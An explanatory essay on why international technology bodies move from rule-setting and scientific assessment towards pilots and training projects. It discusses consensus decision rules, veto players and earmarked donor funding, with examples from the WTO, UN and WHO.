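# Why international technology bodies retreat from contentious mandates to safe applied projects

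## What does it mean for an international body to retreat into applied projects?

An intergovernmental organisation is a standing body that states create, usually by treaty, to manage something that crosses their borders. Thompson and Snidal's *International organization* dates the first such body, a commission for shipping on the Rhine, to 1815. By 1875 states had also founded unions for the telegraph, the post, and weights and measures, which dealt mainly with technical matters and common standards. When a new technology causes alarm, governments and experts still propose international bodies to write rules for it or judge how dangerous it is. Some of the best-known bodies that resulted instead run pilots and training courses and produce toolkits.

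To say that an international body has retreated into applied projects implies that governments once intended it, or gave it the power, to do something harder than what it does now. Judging whether it has retreated therefore starts with its mandate, the tasks and powers that member governments have formally given it, normally in a treaty, charter or resolution.

### Who decides

Member states hold most of the power. They use it through an assembly of all members and a governing body, often called a board or council, in which some members decide on behalf of the rest. The secretariat, or permanent staff, prepares the meetings, drafts the papers and carries out what the members agree. Outside experts, often scientists on a panel, give advice but rarely have a vote.

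These arrangements reduce a single government's control to very different degrees. *The International Authority Database* (Zürn, Tokhi and Binder, 2021) uses the legal texts of 34 organisations to rank their decision-making by how little control each state keeps. An assembly that needs unanimity, such as the summit of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, ranks lowest because any member can block any decision. The UN Security Council ranks higher because its fifteen members can oblige every other UN member to pass a law.

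In the same scheme, a body has authority only if it has some freedom from individual states and its decisions also bind them to some extent. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which scientists assess climate research for governments, has plenty of freedom in forming its advice, but no state has to follow it. Decisions by NATO, the Western military alliance, bind its members tightly, but all of them must agree first. A body's size is a poor guide to its authority. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization, Thompson and Snidal's example of a small consultative body, scores well above the median for authority, while NATO falls in the lowest quarter.

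### Three kinds of work

Rule-setting work means negotiating, adopting or supervising treaties, standards and guidelines meant to change what states or firms do. This includes voluntary guidelines, since they are also meant to change behaviour. Scientific assessment is an expert body's judgement, written for governments, of what is known about a question. It is not binding, but it can be nearly as contentious as a rule, because once a panel has found a technology dangerous, governments that allow it are expected to explain why.

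An applied project is a limited piece of operational work with a practical output, such as a pilot, a toolkit or a training course. It binds nobody outside the project. A demonstration project is an applied project meant to show that an approach works before anyone commits to it widely. Capacity-building covers the training, equipment and advice that help a country use or govern a technology.

These categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. A training course for inspectors supports rule-setting if they enforce a treaty, but it is a standalone project if there is no treaty. A long list of projects also does not prove that a body has retreated. That depends on what happened to its harder work. Liu (2026), in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, estimates from job advertisements that only about 60% of the work at the International Atomic Energy Agency concerns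 energy, its core subject. Much of the rest is health, environment and agriculture, including the use of nuclear techniques to develop new seeds. The agency still inspects nuclear sites.

### Three ways a mandate narrows

A mandate narrows when a body shifts from contested tasks to uncontested ones, and this can happen at three different moments.

Founders can cut their ambitions before the body exists, as when a proposed "IPCC for AI" became the Global Partnership on AI, created for applied projects. Members of an existing body can replace a proposal during negotiation, as when governments at the World Health Organization considered a treaty on health research but settled on demonstration projects. A body can also keep its formal mandate while staff and money go elsewhere. Education has been a core task of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, since its founding, but Liu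 finds that education's share of the agency's hiring has been falling.

The UNESCO example establishes less than the other two. UNESCO drifted from a formal task, but education is not the most contentious subject it handles, so it may not have been avoiding controversy. The example does show how little a body's legal mandate can reveal about its work. A former senior official of the International Monetary Fund told Liu that "the mandate of the IMF has not changed", but that its application kept changing, as did the list of matters the Fund treats as critical to an economy.

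### What would count as evidence

The most obvious way to identify a retreat is to compare a body's founding texts with later ones and see which tasks and powers were removed. If the founders removed them before the body opened, the founding texts will already omit them, so the comparison has to start from an earlier proposal or draft.

The next evidence is the share of budget and staff that goes to each kind of work, but shares can mislead on their own. If a donor doubles the money for training, rule-setting's share of the budget falls even though its funding hasn't changed. A fall in both the share and the amount spent on rule-setting is much better evidence of retreat.

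A third test is to compare how many conventions, standards and assessments a body produces with how many pilots and courses it runs. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, recommends judging an organisation's meetings and outputs against its own past, because organisations differ too much in task and rhythm for a single benchmark. That seems right here too, since two treaties in a decade might be a sharp decline for one body and a record for another.

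What happened to the disputed proposal is probably the most revealing evidence of whether a body has retreated. Members may have voted it down, postponed it, sent it to another forum or accepted a project in its place. Accepting a project instead is about the most direct evidence of retreat, especially if members drop the proposal and adopt the project in the same decision.

The Association of Caribbean States, as Gray describes it, would do well on several of these tests. States founded it in 1994 with ambitious goals of regional integration. Its membership was large and mixed, and it later deliberately gave up economic integration, keeping to tourism, transport, trade facilitation and disaster management. But Gray notes that other organisations already performed many of the functions the Association had hoped to take on, so part of what looks like retreat may have been a sensible division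 of labour.

### Innocent explanations

In every case, it should be checked whether another body has taken over the task. The World Bank lost its first job, postwar reconstruction, largely to the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2023) examines 26 major organisations that states had shut down and finds that other institutions carried on the functions or assets of 21 of them, nine in full and twelve in part. A task that disappears from one body therefore has a fair chance of reappearing in another. However, the study offers little evidence about organisations that shrank but survived, and where functions or assets were carried on only in part, the awkward tasks may be the ones nobody picked up. Checking therefore involves finding the supposed successor and seeing whether it holds the same power.

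Sometimes a body changes its work because its original task is finished. The United States created the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation in 1948 to coordinate the Marshall Plan, and the organisation helped to allocate the aid. When the money ran down in the later 1950s, members kept meeting but produced less. In 1961 they turned it into the OECD, a body for policy coordination, data and country reviews. The move from allocating money to writing reports partly reflected the end of the aid. But it was also partly a retreat, because Gray recounts that before the change members had tried and failed to negotiate a European free trade area, a contested ambition that they dropped.

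The remaining explanation is that governments never granted the power. The UN's Internet Governance Forum can discuss issues but not make decisions, so it cannot have retreated from making them. Strong powers are scarce in general, and many bodies had few to lose. On a scale from 0 to 1, the organisations studied by Zürn and colleagues average 0.14 for monitoring whether states comply and 0.17 for enforcement, against 0.45 for setting the agenda.

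This last explanation is easily confused with the first way of narrowing, in which founders cut their ambitions early. A workable way to separate them is to ask who proposed the larger mandate. The mandate narrowed if a government proposed a power and negotiators removed it, but not if only commentators had wanted that power. Proposals from expert groups that governments commissioned fall between these cases, and there is no clear way to classify them.

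### The selection problem

People who write about retreat tend to choose bodies that retreated. These cases can show how retreat happened but not how common it is, because the sample leaves out bodies that kept their mandates.

Looking only at bodies that retreated can also mislead about causes. If all of them decided by consensus, that is, without a vote because no member formally objects, consensus would look like an explanation, even though bodies such as NATO need every member's agreement and still take binding decisions.

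It helps to choose cases by their circumstances and let the outcomes vary. Gray compares four Caribbean organisations whose members share small markets, thin administrations and a colonial past. The West Indian Federation collapsed by 1962. The Association of Caribbean States narrowed its scope. The Caribbean Community kept its large ambitions but has struggled to carry them out, with a secretariat that lacks real enforcement powers. The Organization of Eastern Caribbean States expanded its role instead. It built a monetary union, and its regional institutions can now draft legislation. Four cases are too few to show how often bodies narrow, and the comparison is somewhat uneven because the last body had fewer and more similar members than the others. Still, anyone looking only at the Association would have thought narrowing was the natural course.

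### Whether any dataset measures retreat

None of the main large datasets on international organisations counts moves from rule-setting to applied projects. Researchers have studied how organisations are founded, designed and dissolved more than how they slowly weaken. Debre and Dijkstra (2022) observed in *Are international organisations in decline?* that scholars had not yet shown systematically whether organisations were declining.

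Data on formal powers are evidence against a general retreat. Zürn and colleagues drew most of their 34 organisations at random from a list of 174, balanced by region and subject, and found that authority had grown over time, including in rule-making. This is the best available check on conclusions drawn from hand-picked failures, but it has large limitations. The series ends in 2013 and includes only organisations still active in 2012, which excludes the worst outcomes. It also leaves out bodies created by other international bodies, which Thompson and Snidal count as a majority of the total. And it records legal texts, so an unused power scores the same as one in daily use. The Measure of International Authority, compiled for 76 organisations by Hooghe, Marks and colleagues in *International authority*, also doesn't show whether powers are used. It tracks the range of policies for which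 each organisation is formally responsible, and on that measure UNESCO's commitment to education has been constant.

*Introducing the Intergovernmental Policy Output Dataset (IPOD)* (Lundgren, Squatrito and colleagues, 2023) codes almost 37,000 acts that the top decision-making bodies of 13 organisations adopted between 1980 and 2015. More than 80% of the acts were legally binding in the 1980s, compared with 52% after 2000. The share of acts that tell somebody what to do or not to do stayed roughly level, and it rose without the European Union, which accounts for over half of all the acts. This suggests that organisations moved towards softer instruments but did not retreat from regulating. The dataset does not show whether projects were growing at the same time, because a pilot or a training course seldom needs an act of the top body.

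Studies of the "vitality" of organisations measure whether they are doing anything at all. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classed 70 economic organisations over the years 1948 to 2013 and found about 52% alive, 38% "zombies" and 10% dead. A zombie still operated, but its members traded less with one another than their size, distance and other basic features would predict. By design, this measure excludes any success outside the original mandate, so a trade body that had turned to useful disaster training would count as a zombie. Gray's 2026 scheme has a separate category, "change", for organisations that adapt, but it does not record the direction of the change. The category covers both the Association of Caribbean States, which gave up integration, and the World Bank of the 1960s, which moved in roughly the opposite direction, from narrow project lending into economic research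 and policy.

Liu's data come nearest to measuring such a retreat. They cover 630,500 job advertisements from 234 organisations between 2007 and 2024. Liu coded 3,106 advertisements by hand to train a language model, which then sorted the full set by subject. This method can detect a contraction quickly. In development organisations whose largest member economy is the United States, the climate share of new jobs fell by about 26 percentage points, relative to organisations led by other states, in the year after Donald Trump's election in 2016. Across all US-led organisations, the estimated fall was about 9 points and not statistically significant.

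The sorting does not distinguish between kinds of work. A lawyer drafting emission rules and an engineer installing solar pumps would both count under "environment". But the advertisements describe each job's tasks, so researchers could recode them as rule-setting, assessment or operational work. Until someone does that or something similar, there will be no figure for how often international bodies retreat.

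## How do consensus rules favour modest projects?

When a body decides by consensus, one formal objection can stop a proposal, so members that want a strict rule have to satisfy the member that wants it least. The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal developed this point into a general theory, the "law of the least ambitious programme", in a 1980 book about fisheries in the north-east Atlantic. The law explains why agreements come out weak, but it doesn't by itself explain why members so often end up with a pilot or a training course.

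### The law and its assumptions

In *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, Hovi and Sprinz (2006) trace Underdal's argument to three assumptions. The first is that a decision needs the consent of every state it is meant to cover, because most international decisions are negotiated agreements. The second is that states act rationally, choosing their positions by the consequences they expect. The third is that each state cares only about its own gains and losses.

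Underdal wrote that "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party" if agreement among all the significant parties is the only way to act and they judge the measure on its own merits, without trading it against something else. He accepted that arguments, payments and political pressure sometimes move a reluctant government. But supporters still have to persuade the opponents, who can block a measure simply by refusing to agree.

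In 1998 Underdal narrowed the claim. A state that refuses to join may be unable to stop the others from going ahead, so only a pivotal state, without which the agreement would be pointless or impossible, has a real veto. Even a superpower isn't always pivotal. Hovi and Sprinz point out that the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases entered into force although the United States had rejected it. But the United States was then the largest emitter, so its refusal still made the treaty much less effective.

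"Ambitious" can mean departing further from the status quo or cooperating more. Hovi and Sprinz use the second meaning, under which a programme is more ambitious if it involves more parties or issues, stricter regulation or more authority above the states. They acknowledge that these criteria can conflict. A toolkit on a dozen subjects for 150 countries would rank above a strict treaty among ten countries on parties and issues, but far lower on strictness and authority. This may be one reason why governments can present such a project as ambitious.

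### Veto players and the joint-decision trap

George Tsebelis developed his theory of veto players for national politics. A "veto player" is any person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo, and the "win set" is the set of alternatives that every veto player prefers to the status quo. Adding a veto player can shrink the win set or leave it unchanged, but can't enlarge it. The set also shrinks as the players' preferences move apart. Underdal's law covers neither effect. If Tsebelis is right, large bodies with mixed memberships should find it hardest to change course.

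Underdal expects the weakest proposal to prevail, whereas Tsebelis expects the status quo to be hard to change, whether it is strict or lax. Tsebelis also gives weight to whoever makes the proposal, since that player can choose the option it likes best from those that would be agreed over the status quo.

In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, Scharpf (1988) tried to explain why the European Community had neither advanced much nor fallen apart. He compared it with West Germany, where the federal government needed the consent of the regional governments, the Länder, for most important policies. The trap has two conditions: central decisions depend directly on the member governments, and those governments must agree unanimously or nearly so.

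The outcome then depends on the "reversion rule", which determines what happens if governments fail to agree. Where no common policy exists yet, each government remains free to act alone, which is the case Underdal had in mind. Where one exists, it continues, and a single satisfied government can keep it in place long after it has stopped working. Scharpf's main example was the Common Agricultural Policy, which members could not bring themselves to scrap even though it generated huge surpluses at the expense of consumers and taxpayers. He thought governments in the trap might fail to agree on an effective common policy and also lose the ability to act on their own.

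Underdal's version best fits the founding negotiations of a body dealing with a new technology, since there is usually no common policy to fall back on. The other two fit better afterwards. A body that starts with a weak mandate can get stuck with it, because unanimity makes a weak mandate as hard to change as a strong one.

### A worked example

In this illustration with invented numbers, four states are considering a rule of stringency a, where a = 0 means no rule. Each state's net gain is b·a − a²/2. The first term is its benefit, where b is the value it places on each unit of stringency. The second is its burden, which grows faster as the rule gets stricter. The four values of b are 5, 4, 3 and 0.5.

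With this formula, a state does best when a = b and breaks even when a = 2b. The first three states therefore prefer a rule to no rule up to a stringency of 10, 8 and 6 respectively, but the fourth does so only up to 1.

| Arrangement | Stringency | Gains of the four states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, strictest possible rule | 1 | 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 0 | 10.5 |
| Three-quarters vote, strictest possible rule | 6 | 12, 6, 0, −15 | 3 |
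| Consensus, with the others each paying 1 to the fourth state | 3 | 9.5, 6.5, 3.5, 0 | 19.5 |

Consensus allows at most a = 1, even though the other three states all want a rule at least three times as strict. If the fourth state also controlled the wording, it would propose its preferred level, 0.5, and the total gain would drop to 5.75.

A three-quarters vote permits anything up to a = 6. At a = 6, the total gain is only 3, less than under consensus, and the fourth state loses 15. If the majority stopped at a = 3, the total gain would be 19.5 and the fourth state would lose 3. The case for majority voting therefore depends on how far the majority goes, and on whether the outvoted state then complies or leaves.

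A side payment of 3 covers that loss exactly, which makes a = 3 acceptable to all four. Even after paying, the other three do much better than they would at a = 1. But the fourth state can hold out for more. Moving from 1 to 3 is worth 12 to the others, so the fourth could demand almost 12 before they would be better off with the weak rule. Scharpf found that buying consent was expensive in West Germany, where the federal government often had to give the Länder lasting improvements in their finances in return for agreeing to national policies. The federal share of total revenue fell from 53% in 1970 to 48% in 1983.

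Payments can also go to the holdout's allies. In the 1980s Britain was the government least willing to accept the European directive on pollution from large combustion plants, which needed unanimity. Hovi and Sprinz recount that other members compensated governments that had sided with Britain until it stood alone and gave way. They add that this worked partly because the European Community was so close-knit that an isolated government had to decide whether holding out was worth it.

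Underdal's 1998 amendment also changes the result. If the first three states could make a rule for themselves and enjoy the same benefits without the fourth, their combined gain would be greatest at a = 4, where it would total 24. But if the fourth state hosts most of the industry in question, a rule that excludes it brings them little, and they have to bargain with it again.

### Why members settle on a project

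In the example, consensus produces a weak rule. If the fourth state valued the rule at b = 0, any rule would leave it worse off, so the states could agree only on a = 0. Underdal's theory alone would then predict that the meeting ends with nothing.

A project avoids this problem because it doesn't bind the states that stay out. If a pilot brings each participant a gain of 0.2 and leaves outsiders no worse off, the fourth state has no reason to block it, and the other three prefer 0.2 to zero. They would much rather have a rule with a = 3, but they can't get one. The same reasoning applies to voluntary declarations, such as the one governments endorsed at the New Delhi AI summit in 2026.

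West German federalism worked in a similar way. Scharpf notes that a Land generally couldn't escape a regulatory programme but could opt out of a scheme in which the federal government matched its spending. He explains that jointly financed programmes were popular with the governments that took part because each could claim full political credit while paying only a share of the cost. As he puts it, "more votes can be bought for less money at each level". Scharpf assumes elected governments facing organised interest groups, so his argument applies better to a regional development fund than to an obscure technical pilot.

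With a modest project, members that wanted a rule can report a first step, and those that opposed it can report that they support cooperation. Consensus helps both groups because, without a recorded vote, it is harder for outsiders to find out who blocked the rule.

Outsiders sometimes block voluntary deals. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), groups of members can negotiate agreements that bind only those who join, but the whole membership has to agree before such a deal enters the WTO's rulebook. Van den Bossche's *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision Making* describes how an agreement on investment facilitation came up at six meetings of the WTO's General Council between March 2024 and February 2025. A few members, who by the end included South Africa and Türkiye, blocked it. In February 2025 they and some others also blocked an agreement on electronic commerce that 66 members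 had asked to add to the rulebook.

Both were sets of rules, however, and adding them to the rulebook would have created a precedent for making law in smaller groups. Outsiders can reasonably fear being pressed to join later. A training course seldom raises that fear. This suggests that a project is safest when it doesn't look like the beginning of a rule, which is awkward for anyone who supports a demonstration project because they hope it will lead to a rule.

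### How common consensus is

The best-known figures come from the International Regimes Database, which covers environmental agreements. In the version that Hovi and Sprinz reproduce, unanimity or consensus was the formal rule in 47% of cases but was used in practice in 79%. The cases are parts of agreements, not whole organisations, and some have more than one rule.

Nearly all of the gap between written rules and practice comes from informal consensus, which accounted for 20% on paper but 58% in practice. Formal unanimity was less common in practice (21%) than on paper (27%). So was qualified majority voting, which requires more than a simple majority (8% in practice, 22% on paper). Many environmental bodies could therefore have outvoted their least willing member but didn't.

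*What Consensus?* (Gould 2016), a working paper, codes the decision rules of 219 organisations, not only environmental ones. It finds that consensus was the primary rule in 27.2% of those founded between 1945 and 1989, but in 60% of those founded between 1990 and 2012. Peace and security organisations used consensus most and banks least; over 70% of banks weighted votes, typically by financial contribution. If consensus pushes bodies towards modest work, newer bodies should be more likely to choose such work.

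But "consensus" covers very different practices. In the WTO, only members present at the meeting can block a decision by objecting, so absence counts as consent, as silence does. The statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency allows a consensus even when two members object. At the International Monetary Fund, the chair of the executive board sums up the "sense of the meeting", a position whose supporters would have enough votes to pass it. A small state has a veto under the WTO's definition but not under the Fund's. Gould concludes that the only constant is the absence of a public vote. The 60% is therefore not the share of new organisations in which every member can block any decision.

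### Why bodies that can vote avoid it

Under the WTO's *Article IX Decision-Making*, members that can't reach consensus are supposed to decide by majority vote, with one vote each, but they hardly ever do. The UN General Assembly can also decide by majority, yet it adopts roughly three-quarters of its resolutions without a vote, according to *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (Lockwood Payton, 2010).

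*In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg, 2002) offers an explanation based on power, from a study of the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). If members voted, many small economies could outvote the United States and the European Community. Under consensus every state is formally equal, but powerful states can use pressure from outside the rules, such as a threat to take their trade elsewhere. Steinberg calls this pressure invisible weighting and the whole arrangement "organized hypocrisy". The search for consensus also reveals what weaker states will accept, which helps powerful states draft proposals that will pass. The resulting agreement looks more legitimate than one adopted by openly weighted votes.

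According to Steinberg, members launched trade rounds by bargaining within the rules, and the results were fairly balanced. But they bargained based on power when they closed the rounds and made binding law, and some weaker states may have ended up worse off than before. This contradicts Underdal's view that no state accepts a loss. A veto evidently gives a weak state little protection if using it would do the state too much harm. Gould is less convinced by the evidence, since only one of the two closings Steinberg examined, the Uruguay Round, clearly favoured the powerful. The Tokyo Round seems to have reflected developing countries' wishes better.

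Steinberg's account makes the pivotal state even more important. If powerful states can overcome small states' objections but not the other way round, a consensus body can produce hard rules when the great powers agree. It will fall back on projects mainly when a great power objects.

Lockwood Payton's broader explanation is that the states that want consensus are those that would lose a vote, whether they are powerful or not. These are often the large economies when each state has one vote, and the small ones when votes are weighted. Members then bargain "in the shadow of the vote", knowing who would win if talks failed. The UN conference on the law of the sea made this explicit in 1974, when delegates agreed not to vote on matters of substance until a two-thirds vote established that they had exhausted all efforts at consensus.

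Risk is another reason. Scharpf argues that cautious governments prefer unanimity even when they would win the current vote, since they might lose the next one. Gould stresses secrecy, because without a public record politicians can strike a bargain abroad and complain about it at home, which matters most to those who face elections. Her statistics fit this explanation. As the founding members' average democracy score rises from just below the middle of the scale to near the top, the estimated probability that an organisation uses consensus rises from 38.8% to 62.3%. She found no such link with American membership, which counts somewhat against the argument from power, although membership is a crude measure of American influence.

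The WTO's current reform debate complicates all these accounts. Third World Network, an advocacy group, reported in August 2026 that the United States and some other members were pressing for "responsible consensus", opt-outs and similar methods. Members were also discussing whether objectors should explain themselves in writing. According to Third World Network's account of the July talks, most developing and least-developed countries opposed any change. These countries would have a majority in a vote, so on Lockwood Payton's theory they should prefer voting. But nobody is offering them a vote. The proposals would make it easier for smaller groups to bring their own agreements into the WTO, and a veto is a better defence against that. Steinberg described consensus as a tool of the powerful, but it now looks more like an obstacle to them.

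Changing the practice could itself be hard. South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026) sets out what each proposal would legally require, from new rules of procedure to an amendment of the founding agreement. An older suggestion, made by Ehlermann and Ehring in *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005), requires less. They wanted members to keep seeking consensus but with "a visible shadow of a vote", so that an objector would know the others might use their formal power to vote.

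### Where the law fails

Hovi and Sprinz give four reasons why the least ambitious programme doesn't always win, and each has a lesson for a body that wants a hard mandate.

Some international bodies decide by vote rather than consensus. In the late 1980s, European talks on catalytic converters stalled over small cars because too many governments opposed strict standards. Changing the decision rule from unanimity to a majority made an ambitious standard possible, although other factors also helped. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances also lets a majority tighten existing controls. Founders who want such a rule should probably include it from the start, because adding it later usually requires the consent of states that would lose their veto.

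Some statistical evidence supports the benefits of voting. Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-making in international organizations*, followed 30 organisations from 1980 to 2011 and found that those with more majority voting increased their output of decisions faster in the long run. The result lost statistical significance when they stopped controlling for differences between years or between organisations. Their measure also counts decisions regardless of content, so a body that adopted many harmless resolutions would score well.

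The second limit is that when states fail to agree, an existing policy often stays in place, as in Scharpf's trap. Under unanimity, the least willing state can block a new measure, but once it is adopted, the most willing state can block its repeal. Hovi and Sprinz cite France's continued support for European farm subsidies and the UN sanctions on Iraq, which any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed in 1990 and could later keep in place.

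Supermajority rules have a similar effect. The convention on trade in endangered species needs a two-thirds vote to ban trade in a species and another to lift the ban, so just over a third of the votes can keep a ban in place. Mandates are therefore safer without expiry dates, because each renewal gives a reluctant state another chance to veto them. But a permanent mandate protects only the legal text, not the money and staff needed to carry it out.

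Third, a unanimity rule can block attempts to reduce a body's powers. In the late 1980s the European Court of Justice made it easier for individuals to enforce European law in national courts. At the treaty negotiations of 1996 and 1997, Britain led a group of governments that wanted to limit the court and its rulings that states could be liable for breaching European law. They needed unanimous support but fell far short of it, and the court kept its powers. A body with an independent court or inspectorate may therefore be able to strengthen its mandate in ways that governments would not have agreed to in advance and can't easily reverse.

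Unanimity can even favour the strictest proposal if the most ambitious state would rather have no deal than a weak one, because that state will veto every weak version and leave the others to choose between the strict one and nothing. Supporters of a hard mandate could in principle do the same by refusing to accept a project as a substitute, but the threat is seldom believable. In the worked example, the most ambitious state gains from even the weakest rule, so the others know it will give in.

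The last limit is the order of voting. Suppose an ambitious state and a reluctant one both prefer either a strict or a weak proposal to nothing. If the strict proposal comes first, the reluctant state vetoes it, knowing that the weak one will pass. If the weak proposal comes first, the ambitious state can veto it, and the reluctant state then accepts the strict one as better than nothing. A chair who wants a rule should therefore avoid leaving a popular project until the end of the agenda, because opponents can then veto the rule and still get the project. But this order helps only if the reluctant state prefers the strict rule to no deal. In the example, the order of voting could decide between stringencies of 0.5 and 0.9, but it could never get the fourth state to accept 3.

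## How does funding steer international bodies towards projects?

Consensus rules limit what an international body's members can adopt together, but much of the body's work doesn't need their agreement. A government that wants a pilot project or a training course can offer to pay for it, and if the secretariat accepts, work can begin even if other members wouldn't have chosen it. A single donor can't produce a treaty this way because the other members have to agree to its terms. How far this pushes a body towards projects depends partly on how much of its income individual donors control.

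### Who controls the money

Assessed contributions are membership dues, which every state must pay and the governing body allocates. For the UN's regular budget, a formula based on capacity to pay sets each state's share. Shares range from 0.001% to a ceiling of 22%, which only the United States has reached (Tamonan, 2026, *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations*). Each member has one vote, so a country that pays 0.001% has the same formal say as the United States over how to spend the dues.

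Voluntary contributions are those that governments, foundations and other organisations choose to give. The recipient can spend unconditional contributions on anything in its approved programme, while donors restrict earmarked ones to a theme, a country or even a single project. UN statistics on development work usually count dues and unconditional contributions together as "core" money.

The World Health Organization (WHO) divides earmarked funding into "thematic" funds, which leave it some choice, and "specified" contributions, which it must spend on particular programmes by a set date. In 2022–23, specified contributions made up 87% of its voluntary income, thematic funds 6%, and money with no conditions 6.6%. A governing body can refuse an earmarked gift, but once it has accepted one, it can't move the money to something else.

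### How earmarked money took over

In *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*, the political scientist Erin Graham (2024) traces the UN's dependence on earmarks to decisions that looked minor at the time. When the UN expanded its technical assistance to poorer countries in the late 1940s, it financed the work with voluntary contributions instead of dues. According to Graham, this freed states from any obligation to pay and gave donors more influence. But the rules prohibited earmarks, so members still decided together how to use the money.

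In the 1960s, the UN began changing its rules to accept money that states such as the Netherlands and Sweden offered to earmark for specific purposes. Graham argues that these donors wanted to add to their general contributions so that the UN could do more, and did not plan to take spending decisions away from the membership. Earmarked funding began to rise steadily in the 1990s while other funding levelled off, and about forty years after the first rule changes it was the dominant form of funding. By then donors were using it to replace general contributions and to constrain the UN's work.

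Graham argues that members would never have agreed to hand over so much control in one step, but that their agreement was not needed. Unanimity therefore only partly protects an existing mandate. A reluctant state may be unable to repeal a body's powers, but it can fund other work until those powers matter less. Graham's earlier article, *Money and multilateralism* (2015), described the result as an increasingly "bilateral" UN, in which individual donors make decisions that once belonged to the whole membership.

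In 2021, donors earmarked 61% of the UN's $60 billion in total funding and nearly 80% of contributions to its development system, the agencies that deliver aid and run projects. The overall share was again 61% in 2024, when $41.4 billion of the UN's $68.3 billion income was earmarked, by Tamonan's count. In the development system, the share was 83.5% in 2022, according to the United Nations, and about 81% in 2023 (United Nations, 2025). The earmarked share is no longer climbing much, but it hasn't been brought down by the Funding Compact, a 2018 agreement in which donors promised more flexible money in return for more transparent and efficient agencies.

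### What a governing body can move

Suppose an agency has a budget of 100 units, of which 20 are core money and 80 are earmarked. If its governing body wants to move 10 units to rule-setting, a tenth of the budget, they must all come from the core money, which is the only part it controls. The move would therefore use half of the core money. If the proportions were reversed, it would use an eighth.

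Earmarked projects can also use up core money. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2024) note in *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?* that agencies often draw on core resources to win earmarked funds, and that the UN has complained that donors do not cover the full cost of their programmes. The numbers in this table are also invented, and its last two rows assume that every 10 units of earmarked money need 1 unit of core money for fundraising and administration.

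| Core money | Earmarked money | Core money spent on running projects | Core money left | Share of it needed for 10 units of rule-setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 12.5% |
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 50% |
| 20 | 80 | 8 | 12 | 83% |
| 20 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

Between the third row and the fourth, a donor gives the agency another 20 units. The agency's total budget rises, but its members have 2 units less to allocate because the donor does not pay all the overheads. Growth in projects then reduces both the amount available for rule-setting and its share of the budget. If donors paid all the overheads, only the share would fall.

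### Why donors want results they can count

A government that pays into a core budget can't trace its money, but if it earmarks the money for a course, it can tell its parliament how many inspectors the course trained. *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) argues that parliaments, auditors and evaluators have put donor governments under growing pressure to show such results. It also cites research finding that voters prefer earmarked aid because they worry about how international organisations spend money.

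International standards are poorly suited to this kind of reporting. A standard may take years to negotiate, and it may fail. If it succeeds, no donor can say which part its money produced. States that paid nothing also benefit, so each donor has a reason to let others pay.

Disagreement between donors reinforces the preference for projects. Heinzel and colleagues point out that donors' aims diverged after the Cold War, which made it harder to agree on expanding mandates financed from core money. Earmarking let each donor pursue its own priorities without resolving the disagreement. Pilot projects offer a similar way around deadlock in bodies that decide by consensus.

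Reinsberg and Siauwijaya suggest that earmarking favours shorter projects and sectors where results are easy to measure. The OECD's *Funding to the multilateral development system* (2026) warns that an organisation dependent on earmarked money may neglect "normative work", the UN's term for developing and promoting norms and standards. Agencies accept earmarking because they compete for the same donors. Reporting on it also takes considerable work, and in 2016 WHO prepared 2,301 interim reports and 699 final ones for individual donors.

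Work with countable results can still be controversial, however. Donors also use aid to support democracy and human rights, which many governments object to. Earmarking seems to favour projects over rules more reliably than it favours safe subjects.

### What shrinking budgets do

Contributions to multilateral development organisations, including development banks and UN agencies, fell by 15% in 2024, from a record $107.6 billion to $91.3 billion. The OECD expects the total to be 23% to 30% below its 2023 level by 2027 if donors carry out their announced cuts.

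Until recently, earmarked money mostly added to core money rather than replacing it. In the donor countries that the OECD tracks, earmarked contributions grew from 11% of all aid in 2010 to 17% in 2021, while core contributions to multilateral organisations stayed at around 27%. The share that governments spent directly shrank. The United Nations reports that core funding for its development system rose by 25% in real terms between 2012 and 2022, while total funding more than doubled. Rule-setting could therefore have lost much of its share of funding over those years without losing any money.

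By 2024, core contributions had fallen to 23% of aid. The OECD says earmarked money may increasingly be displacing them, but its percentages only partly support this. The earmarked share was 18%, one point higher than in 2021, so most of the lost core share appears to have gone back to direct aid. Donors also differ. The United States recently cut its core contributions by $7.3 billion and increased its earmarked ones by $9.4 billion, largely for Ukraine, while Germany did almost exactly the opposite.

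Core contributions to the UN then fell by 27% in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, according to *Cut to the Quick* (2026) by Hendra, a former UN official. The UN's human rights office made fewer than half as many monitoring missions that year as in 2024. Hendra also cites a review by a donor-backed evaluation network, which found that core cuts were weakening policy work and research, and that rushed savings were pushing agencies towards short-term outputs. But operational work also lost funding. Humanitarian funding worldwide fell from $43.3 billion in 2022 to $20.3 billion in 2025, so the cuts don't show that donors were protecting projects at the expense of rules.

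A large member can also attach conditions to its dues by withholding them, though the rules give it no right to do so. The United States owes the UN's regular budget about $2 billion. According to Hendra, it offered in a diplomatic note to pay a significant part of its 2026 dues if the Secretary-General carried out nine reforms.

### The World Health Organization's return to dues

In the 1970s, members' dues provided about three-quarters of WHO's revenue. Members later froze their dues, at first with adjustments for inflation and from 1993 without them. Voluntary contributions overtook dues, which by 2020–21 covered 16% of the approved programme budget.

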